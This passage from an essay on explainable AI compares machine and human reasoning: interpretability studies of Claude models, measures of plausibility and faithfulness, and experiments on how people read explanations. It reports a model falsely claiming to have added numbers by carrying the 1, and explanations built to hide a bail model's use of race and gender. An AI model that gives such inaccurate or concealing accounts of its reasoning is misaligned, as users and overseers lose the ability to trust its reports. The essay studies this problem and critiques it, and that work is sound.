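Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score based on cos(ω(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With a step of 3.19 degrees, the answers on either side would score 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1, so the network does the calculation with several step sizes and adds the scores. Only the right answer gets the maximum every time. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that such transformers used between three and eight step sizes, or frequencies.

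Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by analysing the network's weights and by removing parts of the calculation. They also explained a feature of its training called grokking, in which a network first memorises its examples and only much later, apparently all at once, starts to get new cases right. The rotation method had been growing gradually while the memorised answers were still in place, and the network then shed them.

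The network adds two numbers by multiplying cosines, which no pupil does, so its steps are clearly not human ones. Its representation is closer to a human one, since anyone who counts forward on a clock face treats numbers as positions on a circle. The network could also have learned a different method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes earlier work in which different training settings produced networks with qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. Two machines with the same outputs may therefore be only weakly equivalent to each other, as well as to a person.

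How strange a method looks can also depend on the tools researchers use to study it. Earlier findings suggested that networks learn a different and less readable method for modular multiplication than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this impression came from analysing the networks with mathematics suited to addition. With mathematics suited to multiplication, the method was readable. The network replaces each number with an exponent and adds the exponents.

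In arithmetic that wraps round at 7, one can multiply 2 by 4 by adding exponents. The number 2 can be written as 3² and 4 as 3⁴, because 9 and 81 leave remainders of 2 and 4 when divided by 7. Adding the exponents gives 3⁶, or 729, which leaves a remainder of 1, as does the ordinary product, 8. For centuries, engineers multiplied in a similar way, using slide rules to add logarithms.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

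The networks above solve problems that people can already solve. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself, plays better than any person, and it may represent features of a position for which people have no concept. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues developed a method for extracting such concepts from the program and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters. All four improved at solving positions that illustrated the concepts.

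Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge may go beyond what people know, but not beyond what they can learn. Their experiment had only four players, and solving positions chosen to illustrate a concept does not show that the players became stronger at chess in general. It also does not show that they use the concept as AlphaZero does, because they may have learned to find the same moves by their own reasoning. The experiment does give some evidence that experts can learn a way of seeing a position that no human expert knew before.

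### Steps that people would recognise

Some of the calculations that Lindsey and colleagues traced look much more human than the two routes to 95. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin was also active, so the model did not depend entirely on the step through Texas.

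In a medical example with the same structure, Lindsey and colleagues described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked the model which other symptom to enquire about. It suggested visual disturbances. The prompt did not mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features representing it were active inside the model. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gall bladder. A doctor might well go through the same steps, though the researchers stress that these were textbook symptoms and that their diagram shows only part of what happened inside the model.

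### A possible global workspace in language models

A larger resemblance is in how a language model organises its processing. According to global workspace theory, an influential account of the human brain, many specialised processes run in parallel, mostly outside awareness. A small part of their information enters a shared workspace. Other processes can then use it, and the person can report it and reason with it.

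Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They built a tool that estimates, for each word or word fragment, which changes to the model's internal state would make it more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. The tool averages this effect over 1,000 prompts, which helps to separate words the model is generally disposed to produce from those it happens to produce in one text. The representations identified this way form what the researchers call the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variation in any layer's activity.

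Researchers selected a set of a model's internal representations, called its J-space, only because the model could put them into words, and found that the model also reasons with them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in its J-space although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the corresponding new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

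The resemblance to the human workspace also depends on what the model can do without the J-space. In one example, the researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the J-space representation of Spanish for that of French. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still noticed an inserted French sentence. Results across eight passages followed the same pattern. People likewise follow the grammar of their own language without thinking about it, but have to think to answer a question about that grammar.

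Anthropic invited comments from several outside experts, including two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, accept that the correspondences are numerous, and list important differences:

- In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and all or nothing. Tests added after their first draft found quick transitions of this kind in the J-space, but they consider the point not yet fully demonstrated.
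- The J-space can hold about 25 active concepts, against three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. Many of the 25 overlap, and a later analysis put the number of coherent ideas at about six.
- The brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops between regions. A transformer passes information through its layers in one direction, and can only loop by producing text and then reading it.
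- The theory predicts special workspace neurons in the brain, whereas the J-space shares its units with the rest of the model's processing.

The model therefore resembles people mainly in function, in that similar kinds of task draw on shared information. Their representations are only partly alike, because those in the J-space are tied to words while people also think in images, and their physical parts are hardly alike at all. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. Their evidence comes mostly from a company studying its own models, but they have released their code, and *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model.

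The finding may help explain the false account of how a model added 36 and 59. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in its J-space in the right order before the answer, 49. So the model can have the results of its arithmetic available to report, but not the method. Dehaene and Naccache see a parallel with the limits of human introspection, but add that researchers have not yet documented this well enough. Swapping number words worked poorly, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the tool fails to capture how the model represents them.

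### Image models and human judgments of similarity

Representational alignment is the degree to which a model's internal representations have the same structure as people's. Researchers can't read either set directly, so they compare which things people and the model treat as similar. They show people three pictures and ask for the odd one out, then check whether the model's representation of that picture is the furthest from the other two.

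People sort things at several levels, so that a dalmatian belongs with other dogs, and dogs belong with other animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found that image models did not capture all of these levels. The researchers trained one model to imitate human judgments and used it to adjust others. The adjusted models agreed more with people about which pictures are similar, and were more often uncertain where people were uncertain.

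This resemblance holds for relations among representations, and the researchers produced it by training for it. We can infer little from it about how a model gets from the pixels to the representation, or from the representation to an answer. Two people may agree that a whale is more like a cow than like a shark, one because of a biology lesson and the other because of seeing a whale feed its calf.

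### The argument against mechanistic chauvinism

Millière and Rathkopf introduced the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for this way of dismissing machines. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024), they trace it to an assumption that if a model's strategy differs substantially from the human one, its solution does not generalise.

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish performance, which is how well a system's behaviour meets the standard for a task, from competence, which is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an examination performs well without competence. Much the same is true of a system that answers from a giant table of memorised sums, since it can't answer when a sum is missing from the table. But a network that has learned a general procedure for adding can handle new sums, and Millière and Rathkopf see no reason to deny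 it competence because people use a different procedure. They judge competence by how general and flexible the method is.

The modular addition network supports the view that a method shows competence if it works on new cases. The network first memorises answers, then learns a rotation method that works on sums it has not seen. Only the rotation method counts as competence on this view, although people don't add in either way. The evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku is more mixed. It uses a memorised table for last digits, as people do, and applies the same table to star charts and journal volumes. But the researchers' 10,000 test sums used numbers of at most two digits, so they do not establish how far the method extends.

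Millière and Rathkopf argue that human cognition can be a starting point for studying language models without being a standard that every competent system must meet. They are replying to the objection that it is the only suitable yardstick, because human thinking is the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language and the models learn from text written by people. In their view, researchers presumably have to begin with human abilities, because they need some idea of what to look for. But researchers should revise their categories as they learn how the models work, and they might end with categories that fit machines better than people.

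Millière and Rathkopf add that whether a model has a given competence should be an empirical question. If the definition of a competence included the physical parts that produce it in people, no silicon computer could have it, and no experiment could show otherwise. They therefore recommend comparing the algorithms of people and models rather than their hardware.

The reply refutes the view that a nonhuman method proves incompetence. A more cautious critic could say that if a system uses a human method, there is some reason to expect it to succeed and fail where humans do, and that this reason is missing when the method is unfamiliar. That seems right, but it is a reason to test the system more widely, or to study its method, before relying on it.

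Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. Millière and Rathkopf warn that a representation inside a network may look human but contribute little to what the network does. In the Spanish passages, for example, the word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in every task, including those in which swapping it changed nothing. Someone who had only looked for the word might have concluded that the model was thinking about Spanish in order to write in it.

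### Training systems to reason more like people

If a system reasoned as people do, a human-like explanation of its outputs could also be true. This is the case once the lender drops the phone from its model. Making a system reason this way may reduce its accuracy, though, a possibility Keswani and colleagues set aside in their survey. For the lender, any loss of accuracy depends on the four kinds of applicant on which the two models disagree. If people with old phones repay less often, the more human model may make more mistakes.

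An AI system can perform worse when its methods are closer to human ones. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained one Go network on the games of human experts and another of the same design only on games against itself. The first was more accurate at predicting professional players' moves, but the second played much better. Similarly, chess grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero that a program restricted to existing human concepts would have lacked.

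Muttenthaler and colleagues report that adjusting image models to better match human judgments improved their performance on a range of standard machine-learning tasks and made them more reliable on kinds of pictures absent from their training data. A plausible reason that image models differ from Go programs here is that people invented the categories used to sort pictures, whereas the rules of Go determine who wins. Even if a model has more human-like representations, a human-like explanation of its output could still be false, because the model could use those representations in a way that no person does.

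A more direct approach is to train a model's explanations and see whether its reasoning changes to match. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour in the same situations also improved when it was not interrupted, although they had not trained that behaviour, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space while it worked. When they suppressed representations of this kind, the trained model's score on a deception test rose from 0.05 to 0.23, which undid part of the improvement. Learning what to say about its conduct had apparently changed how the model decided what to do. The experiment concerned ethical conduct, however, and it is not yet known whether a model trained to describe carrying the 1 when adding numbers would start to add that way.

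## Human-likeness as a standard for explanations

Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which is the explanation a schoolteacher would have given. By the standard of human-likeness this explanation was nearly ideal, but it misdescribed the calculation. Researchers often judge explanations by human-likeness but call it plausibility or comprehensibility.

### Human-likeness, plausibility and comprehensibility

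An explanation can match what a person would say, convince its reader, or be easy to follow, and it can do any one of these without the other two. The applicant whom the lender refused might receive one of these answers:

- "Your DTI is over policy and you have a thin file." A loan officer might write exactly this to a colleague. The applicant does not know that DTI is the ratio of debt to income, or that a thin file is a short credit history, so she can't follow the answer and it doesn't convince her. It is only human-like.
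- Three pages of coefficients, each to six decimal places. No loan officer would explain a refusal this way and she can't follow a line of it, but she believes it because it looks thorough. It is only plausible.
- "Your application arrived on a Tuesday." She understands this at once and does not believe it, and no loan officer would say it. It is only comprehensible.

Human-likeness depends on whose explanation serves as the comparison, whereas plausibility and comprehensibility depend on who reads the explanation. A loan officer would give explanation A (high debt and a short credit history), but the engineer who wrote the formula might well give B, the formula itself, so either could count as human-like.

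Published definitions often conflate these ideas. *Unifying VXAI* lists several papers that define comprehensibility as similarity to the reasons a human expert would choose. By that definition, the answer about the thin file would be highly comprehensible. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines plausibility as the fit between an explanation and the user's understanding of how the model works. By that definition, A is plausible to an applicant who imagines the model as a loan officer, and C (the old phone) is plausible to an engineer who has seen the weights. Jacovi and Goldberg found that most papers do not state which criterion they use.

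### Measuring overlap with human reasons

Researchers often use intersection over union to score the match between the features an explanation highlights and those that people have marked. It divides the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one of them:

score = (features in both sets) / (features in either set)

Suppose a loan officer reads the application and marks high debt (D) and short credit history (H). The three explanations then score as follows:

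| Explanation | Features it names | In both sets | In either set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D, H | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | D, H, P | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| C | P | 0 | 3 | 0 |

B scores a third less than A because it mentions the phone, even though the phone contributed more to the refusal than the other two features together. The score also doesn't depend on what an explanation says about the features it names. "You have too little debt and too long a credit history" would score 1, like A, although both claims are false.

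To compare feature attributions with the human marks, researchers must either choose a cut-off or calculate a correlation. For D, H and P, the correlation between the formula's scores (1, 1 and 3) and the officer's marks (1, 1 and 0) is −1, the lowest possible. An attribution of 1, 1 and 0, which conceals the phone completely, would get the highest possible correlation.

There is a good reason to want such measures. *Explanation Alignment* points out that people who check heat maps by eye can review only a few, and may miss problems or pick flattering examples. A score calculated over thousands of images avoids this. But *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects that the human marks do not depend on the model. The loan officer would mark the same two features whatever formula the lender used, so agreement with her marks can't show that an explanation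 describes the lender's actual formula rather than another.

An edge detector is a simple program that traces the outlines of objects in a picture. It doesn't use the image classifier, but its outline of a bird can be mistaken for a heat map explaining why the classifier labeled the picture "bird". So a viewer can't tell by looking whether such a picture depends on the classifier.

The source of the marks therefore matters. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes marks that follow from how the data were generated from marks that express human judgment. If experimenters add a coloured square to every picture of one class and make sure nothing else separates the classes, they know what an accurate classifier must be using, so they can test whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the square. Comparing an explanation with the loan officer's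 marks tests only whether it agrees with the loan officer.

Researchers have often tested explanations for plausibility, meaning agreement with people. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023; XAI is short for explainable AI) cites a review in which 68 of 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation used plausibility. The review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), also warns against confusing plausibility with correctness. Its count is several years old, but *Unifying VXAI* still included plausibility among its criteria in 2025.

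### Systems built to explain themselves as people do

Some researchers have designed systems to explain themselves as humans do. Early expert systems explained a conclusion by listing the rules they had applied. Michael Wick and William Thompson argued in 1992 that such a list suits the engineers who maintain a system better than the people who use it. Their program REX, which they tried on problems with concrete dams, took an expert system's conclusion and used additional knowledge of the subject to construct a separate argument for users. The argument could leave out steps the expert system had taken and include support that system had never considered. Wick and Thompson compared this with the way human experts present a case for a diagnosis instead of retracing their thoughts. They claimed that reconstruction gave users better explanations, but not that it recorded the system's reasoning.

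In 2018, Upol Ehsan and colleagues introduced a technique they called rationalization, which explains a machine's behaviour as if a person had behaved that way. They asked people to think aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. They trained a neural network on these recordings to produce the kind of sentence a player would say about a given situation and move, then used it to explain an AI player's moves. In their experiments, participants found these explanations more satisfying than the alternatives. In a 2019 follow-up, people rated the sentences for human-likeness, understandability, adequacy as a justification, and the confidence they inspired.

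Ehsan and colleagues accepted that a sentence explaining an AI player's move need not reveal how the player chose it. If the network that generates the sentence uses only the situation and the move, it will produce the same sentence for two programs that make the same move for different reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg use text generators trained on human-written explanations as their example of a method whose explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful.

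Training on human explanations can also spoil a design that seems faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, discuss text classifiers in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor classifies the text from them. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor has no other input.

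Training a model to highlight the words people would highlight can hide its biases. In an invented example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. Suppose the selector has had this training but has also learned that "Iran" is a better sign of a negative review than "disappointed". It classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which answers "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have made the verdict positive. If a human annotator had marked "disappointed", the explanation would get a perfect overlap score. A reader would take the verdict for an innocent misreading and miss the bias against Iran.

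Jacovi and Goldberg also tested existing systems for hidden signals by trying to predict a system's verdict from only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews with two possible verdicts, they succeeded 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the design did not prevent the predictors from using the positions, though, as Jacovi and Goldberg say, it does not prove that the predictors did so.

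### From nonhuman methods to nonhuman explanations

McCarthy held that AI need not confine itself to human methods. One can extend this to explanations as follows:

1. An AI system may reach an output by a method that no person would use.
2. An explanation of the output should report the method that produced it.
3. Therefore, a correct explanation may be unlike any that a person would give.

If the argument works, an explanation is not wrong just because it looks odd. Jin and colleagues argue similarly, comparing a method of explanation to a telescope, which people should judge by whether it shows what is there.

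It is safe to say that machines may use different methods from people. The loan formula uses the phone, for example, and the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds by rotation. Jin and colleagues go further and describe the decision processes of people and machines as inherently different. That is harder to accept after the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as a person might, because a human-like explanation of that answer would have been largely right.

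Wick and Thompson would dispute that an explanation should report the method. Someone who uses an expert system may care more about whether its conclusion is sound than about how the system reached it. Mathematicians likewise publish a proof without the failed attempts that led to it. Such a justification is useful, but the applicant asked why this lender refused her, and explanation A gives reasons why a lender might reasonably do so. If she pays off her debts and waits until she has a long credit history, her score will be 0 + 0 + 3 = 3, and the lender will refuse her again. People often misreport their own reasons too, which makes their explanations a poorer model for machines to copy.

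A better objection is that the conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises, because an explanation of an unfamiliar method needs unfamiliar content but can still have a familiar form. Tim Miller's 2019 survey of social science research found that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and expect one or two causes chosen to suit them instead of a complete list. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of Elmo, who drank water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. The psychologist Ruth Byrne drew similar lessons in 2019 from research on how people imagine alternatives to what happened. For example, they more readily imagine changing an action that was under someone's control than one that wasn't.

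None of this requires an explanation to name causes that would have influenced a person's decision. "You would have got the loan if you had applied from a newer phone" is short, contrastive and about something the applicant controls. It is also true, since her score would have been 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, yet no loan officer would say it. The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a correct explanation may differ in content from one a person would give.

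*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* would relax the requirement on content as well. It proposes that explanations draw on knowledge of the field and established ways of reasoning, even if they match the algorithm less exactly. In support, it cites users who wanted concrete examples tied to the context of care, found technical explanations unintelligible, and never asked how the algorithm worked. It concedes that such explanations may be inaccurate or invented. The users' remarks are good evidence that they want explanations they can follow, but not that they would accept a plain explanation after learning that it was false.

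However, form and content are not completely independent, because readers infer things from the form. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect people to do the same with AI systems. If a translation program keeps translating "doctor" as male, users may say it believes that all doctors are men. Similarly, someone who sees highlighted words may assume they are a summary the system based its decision on, or evidence it picked out after deciding.

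Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an explanation must describe the causes correctly and that what readers naturally infer from it must also be true. Their remedy for highlighted text is to reverse the order of work, so that the model decides from the full text before it selects any words. A check then confirms that it would make the same decision from those words alone, so the reader can correctly take them as evidence. In the loan model, A would fail this check, because D and H alone give a score of 2 and the lender would approve. C would pass, because P alone gives 3.

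Jacovi and Goldberg reject the idea that their examples call for more plausible explanations. People explain things to teach, check one another's understanding, assign blame and persuade, among other purposes. Someone who asks about an AI system's decision wants to understand it, and may not want to be persuaded that it is right. If the decision is wrong, a system designed to persuade will make an innocent mistake look more like a lie. They therefore regard the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. Persuasion can be appropriate, as when a doctor wants to convince a patient of a diagnosis, but only if the diagnosis is correct.

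### Six reasons for preferring plausible explanations

Jin and colleagues examine six reasons researchers might give for using plausibility as a criterion, and conclude that researchers should not use it to evaluate or improve explanation methods.

One reason to prefer plausible explanations is that they are easier to understand. Jin and colleagues agree that familiar features help, but deny that they are necessary. They describe a classifier that tells bees from flies by relying on the flowers in the picture. A heat map over the flowers may puzzle people, who can't tell which feature it is highlighting. If a short text says that the model used the flowers, people understand the explanation, even though flowers are a bad reason to call an insect a bee. The best reply is that many methods produce only heat maps, and familiar regions are easier to interpret without text, but this is a reason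 to add the text. Familiarity can also lead people to understand the wrong thing, as when everyone who reads A understands it but nobody learns about the phone.

Jin and colleagues also argue that plausibility does not indicate transparency, which they equate with a truthful account of the model's workings. In their causal diagram, once an explanation is fixed, its plausibility depends on what people would have said and its truthfulness depends on the model, so knowing one reveals nothing about the other. This follows only if nothing else connects people's reasons with the model's, but they are often connected because both people and models learn from the same world. Suppose a classifier recognises bicycles correctly in thousands of varied pictures, and a heat map indicates that it relies only on the sky. An engineer would reasonably suspect the heat map. Plausibility can thus be a clue to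 truthfulness when someone already has good evidence about the model, but it is a weak clue because the classifier may have found a shortcut.

A third reason is that plausible explanations increase trust. Jin and colleagues separate trust in one output from trust in the system as a whole. A convincing explanation makes a doctor more likely to accept the diagnosis in front of her. If she then learns that the diagnosis was wrong, the good explanation makes the system seem less predictable, and a single such experience can destroy her trust in it. Many users may never discover the error, but Jin and colleagues call trust gained this way unethical because it leaves users open to manipulation. They also prove, in a simplified model, that a doctor and a system can't do better together than either would alone if plausibility is unrelated to correctness. Patients can still benefit when doctors defer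 to a system more accurate than they are, but that benefit comes from the system's accuracy and doesn't require an explanation.

An explanation of a model's output is correct if it matches how the model produced that output, just as a description of a picture is correct if it matches the picture. The most natural reason for judging AI explanations by human ones may nonetheless be the belief that human explanations are the correct answers. People judge one another's explanations by common knowledge, and AI researchers routinely score outputs against human answers. The difficulty for Jin and colleagues is that researchers seldom know how a model produced its output, so they use human answers as a substitute. This is reasonable where independent evidence shows that the model works as people do, as it would for a lender that dropped the phone from its formula. Without such evidence, researchers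 are assuming the similarity to human reasoning that they need to establish.

Jin and colleagues argue that a plausibility score depends on the model as well as on the method of explanation, so researchers may be wrong to take a better score as evidence of a better method. The lender can raise the overlap score to 1 in two ways. It can drop the phone from the formula, so that an accurate explanation names only debt and credit history. This changes the model but not the method of explanation. Or it can keep the formula D + H + 3P and send out explanation A, which is false. An engineer might answer that she wants a better system and does not care which part improved. That is reasonable while she is training the model, because human marks can help it learn the right features, but it does not justify using the marks to choose among explanations of a finished model.

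Jin and colleagues tested whether an explanation method's plausibility carries over to other tasks by comparing twelve methods on grading brain tumours and classifying knee injuries. Plausibility scores on the two tasks were only moderately correlated, and they were significantly higher for the brain scans. The networks averaged about 89% accuracy on the brain task and 70% on the knee task, which may account for some of the difference.

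The last reason is that a good explanation is usually a sign of a correct conclusion. Jin and colleagues think people rely on this assumption whenever they argue, and regard someone who argues convincingly for a false conclusion as dishonest. Developers have not built this assumption into their explanation methods. In earlier work on medical images, some of the same researchers found no statistically significant difference in plausibility between explanations of correct and incorrect outputs. They also report correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the model's decisions for 16 methods on brain scans. So plausibility may carry a little information about correctness, and developers could try to make it carry more. Jin and colleagues recommend this use of plausibility as a means, with explanations that look convincing when the output is right and unconvincing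 when it is wrong.

### Convincing explanations of wrong outputs

Jin and colleagues call an explanation misleading if it is plausible and the output it explains is wrong. They think developers who select explanation methods for plausibility will inevitably produce misleading explanations, because every realistic model makes mistakes and the developers select methods without regard to which outputs are wrong.

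Suppose a model grades 100 brain scans and gets 90 right. One explanation method produces convincing heat maps for 60% of scans, whether or not the grade is right, so about 6 of the 10 wrong grades get one. If the developers switch to a method whose maps are convincing 90% of the time, about 9 do. The model makes the same 10 mistakes, but doctors are less likely to notice them. The developers could avoid this only with a model that makes no mistakes or a method whose maps become less convincing when the model is wrong.

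A faithful explanation can also be misleading in this sense. A heat map may correctly show that the model relied on the tumour, and a doctor may then accept a wrong grade because the model relied on the right area. Jin and colleagues suggest telling users how often misleading explanations occur, and showing the second most likely diagnosis with its own explanation so that doctors have an alternative to weigh.

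To test the prediction, the researchers evaluated 16 methods of explaining networks that grade brain tumours, using 370 test cases (74 scans for each of five similar networks). They measured plausibility as the share of highlighted features that lay inside the tumour outlines people had drawn. Methods with higher average plausibility produced a larger percentage of misleading explanations, and the correlation was strong. This is close to what one would expect arithmetically, since a method that scores higher on all scans will tend to score higher on the misgraded ones. The result is useful mainly because it shows that any drop in the methods' plausibility on wrong outputs was too small to prevent this correlation. Five of the more truthful methods showed the same tendency, but five are too few for a statistical test.

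Jin and colleagues examined whether doctors act on plausible explanations by reanalysing an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each classified tumours on 25 scans as high or low grade. The surgeons gave a first opinion, saw the AI system's grade with a heat map, and then gave a final opinion. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgment. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions in which the surgeon's final opinion agreed with the AI system, and 3.82 for the 95 in which it did not.

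The difference is large and statistically significant, and plausible explanations still seemed to increase agreement after the researchers adjusted for how easy each scan was. But surgeons who agreed with the AI system from the start may have rated its heat maps more generously, and the analysis did not adjust for their first opinions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that agreement also includes cases in which surgeons reached the same grade without accepting the system's advice. In addition, the question each surgeon answered measures human-likeness using that surgeon as the standard. A heat map that showed a surgeon something she had missed might therefore have convinced her and still received a low rating.

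### An unfair bail model

Jin and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani tested whether an explanation could hide a model's unfairness from 47 law students, who were trained to object to it. The model used race and gender to make bail decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote explanations that agreed with most of these decisions but left out race and gender and named features the students considered acceptable. Such explanations can fit the decisions well because other features may be correlated with the missing ones. For instance, if people of different races mostly live in different districts, a rule about postcodes will reproduce many decisions that depend on race.

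The students were much more willing to trust the model when shown these explanations than when shown ones that mentioned race and gender. Their legal knowledge did not protect them, because they could not tell what the explanations had left out. An overlap score would not have helped either, since the misleading explanations named the features a fair-minded lawyer would have marked. The explanations were designed to deceive, so the experiment shows that such deception is possible, but not how often ordinary methods produce it by accident. The students were also judging whether they would trust a model, not deciding real cases.

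### How people read explanations by comparison with their own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer an account of why human-like explanations can mislead readers even when nobody intends it. They propose that people first assume an AI system will decide as they would. When people see the system's explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given for each possible answer, and shift their prediction towards the answer whose explanation it most resembles.

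Yang and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose the possible labels for a picture are "toaster" and "quill", and a viewer thinks there is a 70% chance that the system answered "toaster". The system's heat map looks more like what she would have drawn for a quill, so she considers it three times as likely to appear if the answer was "quill". The probability of "quill" rises from 30% to

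(0.3 × 3) / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.9 / 1.6, or about 56%.

To test the theory, the researchers showed people 89 pictures with two labels each and asked which label an image classifier had chosen. The classifier had mislabelled 59 of the pictures. One group of 41 participants saw no explanations, and another of 46 saw heat maps. Two other groups drew around the regions they thought mattered for each label, and the researchers used these drawings as the human explanations for comparison.

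Without explanations, participants expected the classifier to choose the right label 73% of the time, but it was right on only about a third of the pictures. Heat maps improved participants' predictions by about 14 percentage points on the pictures the classifier got wrong, and made them slightly worse on those it got right. Overall, they made predictions worse on 33 of the 89 pictures. The theory's predictions for individual pictures had a correlation of 0.86 with participants' responses, and a version that ignored the heat maps did significantly worse.

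People may simply expect image classifiers to be accurate, which would also explain the 73%. The pictures were easy for people, so participants' own labels were usually right, and the experiment could not separate expecting the classifier to be correct from expecting it to agree with them. The heat-map finding is stronger evidence for the theory because it depends on comparison with regions that other people drew. It concerns everyday objects, and Yang and colleagues note that their theory still needs testing on text and tables of data.

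If people read explanations in the same way elsewhere, a reader of A will assume that the lender's model decides much as a loan officer would. She will expect it to refuse an applicant with high debt, a short credit history and a new phone, and to approve one with no debt, a long history and an old phone. But the model approves the first, whose score is only 2, and refuses the second, whose score is 3. C is more likely to correct these expectations because it does not resemble the explanation she would have given herself. On this account, human explanations still help designers predict what readers will infer from an explanation, including their mistakes.

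## Whether people's explanations report their own reasoning

Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant and records high debt and a short credit history as her reasons, but she actually turns people down for untidy forms without knowing it. A machine could resemble her in its reasoning, by penalising untidy forms, or in its explanations, by citing debt and credit history when it had decided on some other ground.

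Judging AI explanations by human-likeness means comparing them with what people say about their own reasoning. If people usually report their reasoning accurately, an explanation that sounds like theirs describes a way people reason, but otherwise it may describe a way nobody reasons. Overlap scores are open to the same doubt, because annotators mark the words or pixels they believe matter to their judgment, and other things may have influenced them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false claim to have carried the 1 might even be typical of people, if they too describe a textbook method after using a different one.

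### Causes that people fail to name

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often can't say what influenced their judgments. Posing as consumer researchers, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. A survey of 378 people with four different nightgowns also found a preference for the one on the right.

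In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Such pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer, in this case the brand Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Some of them may have been right, since about half of those who gave the expected answer would presumably have given it anyway, but the experiment can't show which ones.

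An older experiment, by Norman Maier in 1931, is harder to explain away. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. Most didn't think of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked about the room. They then typically found this solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier watched him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had already found to be useless. Everyone in this group said the twirling had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

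Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their own behaviour by judging which causes would be plausible. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies weren't there. If so, an outsider should be able to explain his behaviour about as well as he can.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking participants to read a woman's application for a job as a counsellor. They varied five facts, such as whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and measured how each affected participants' judgments of her. The participants then said how much each fact had influenced them. Outsiders who had not read the application said how such facts would influence them. Nisbett and Wilson report these correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

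| Judgment of the applicant | Participants' reports and the actual effects | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
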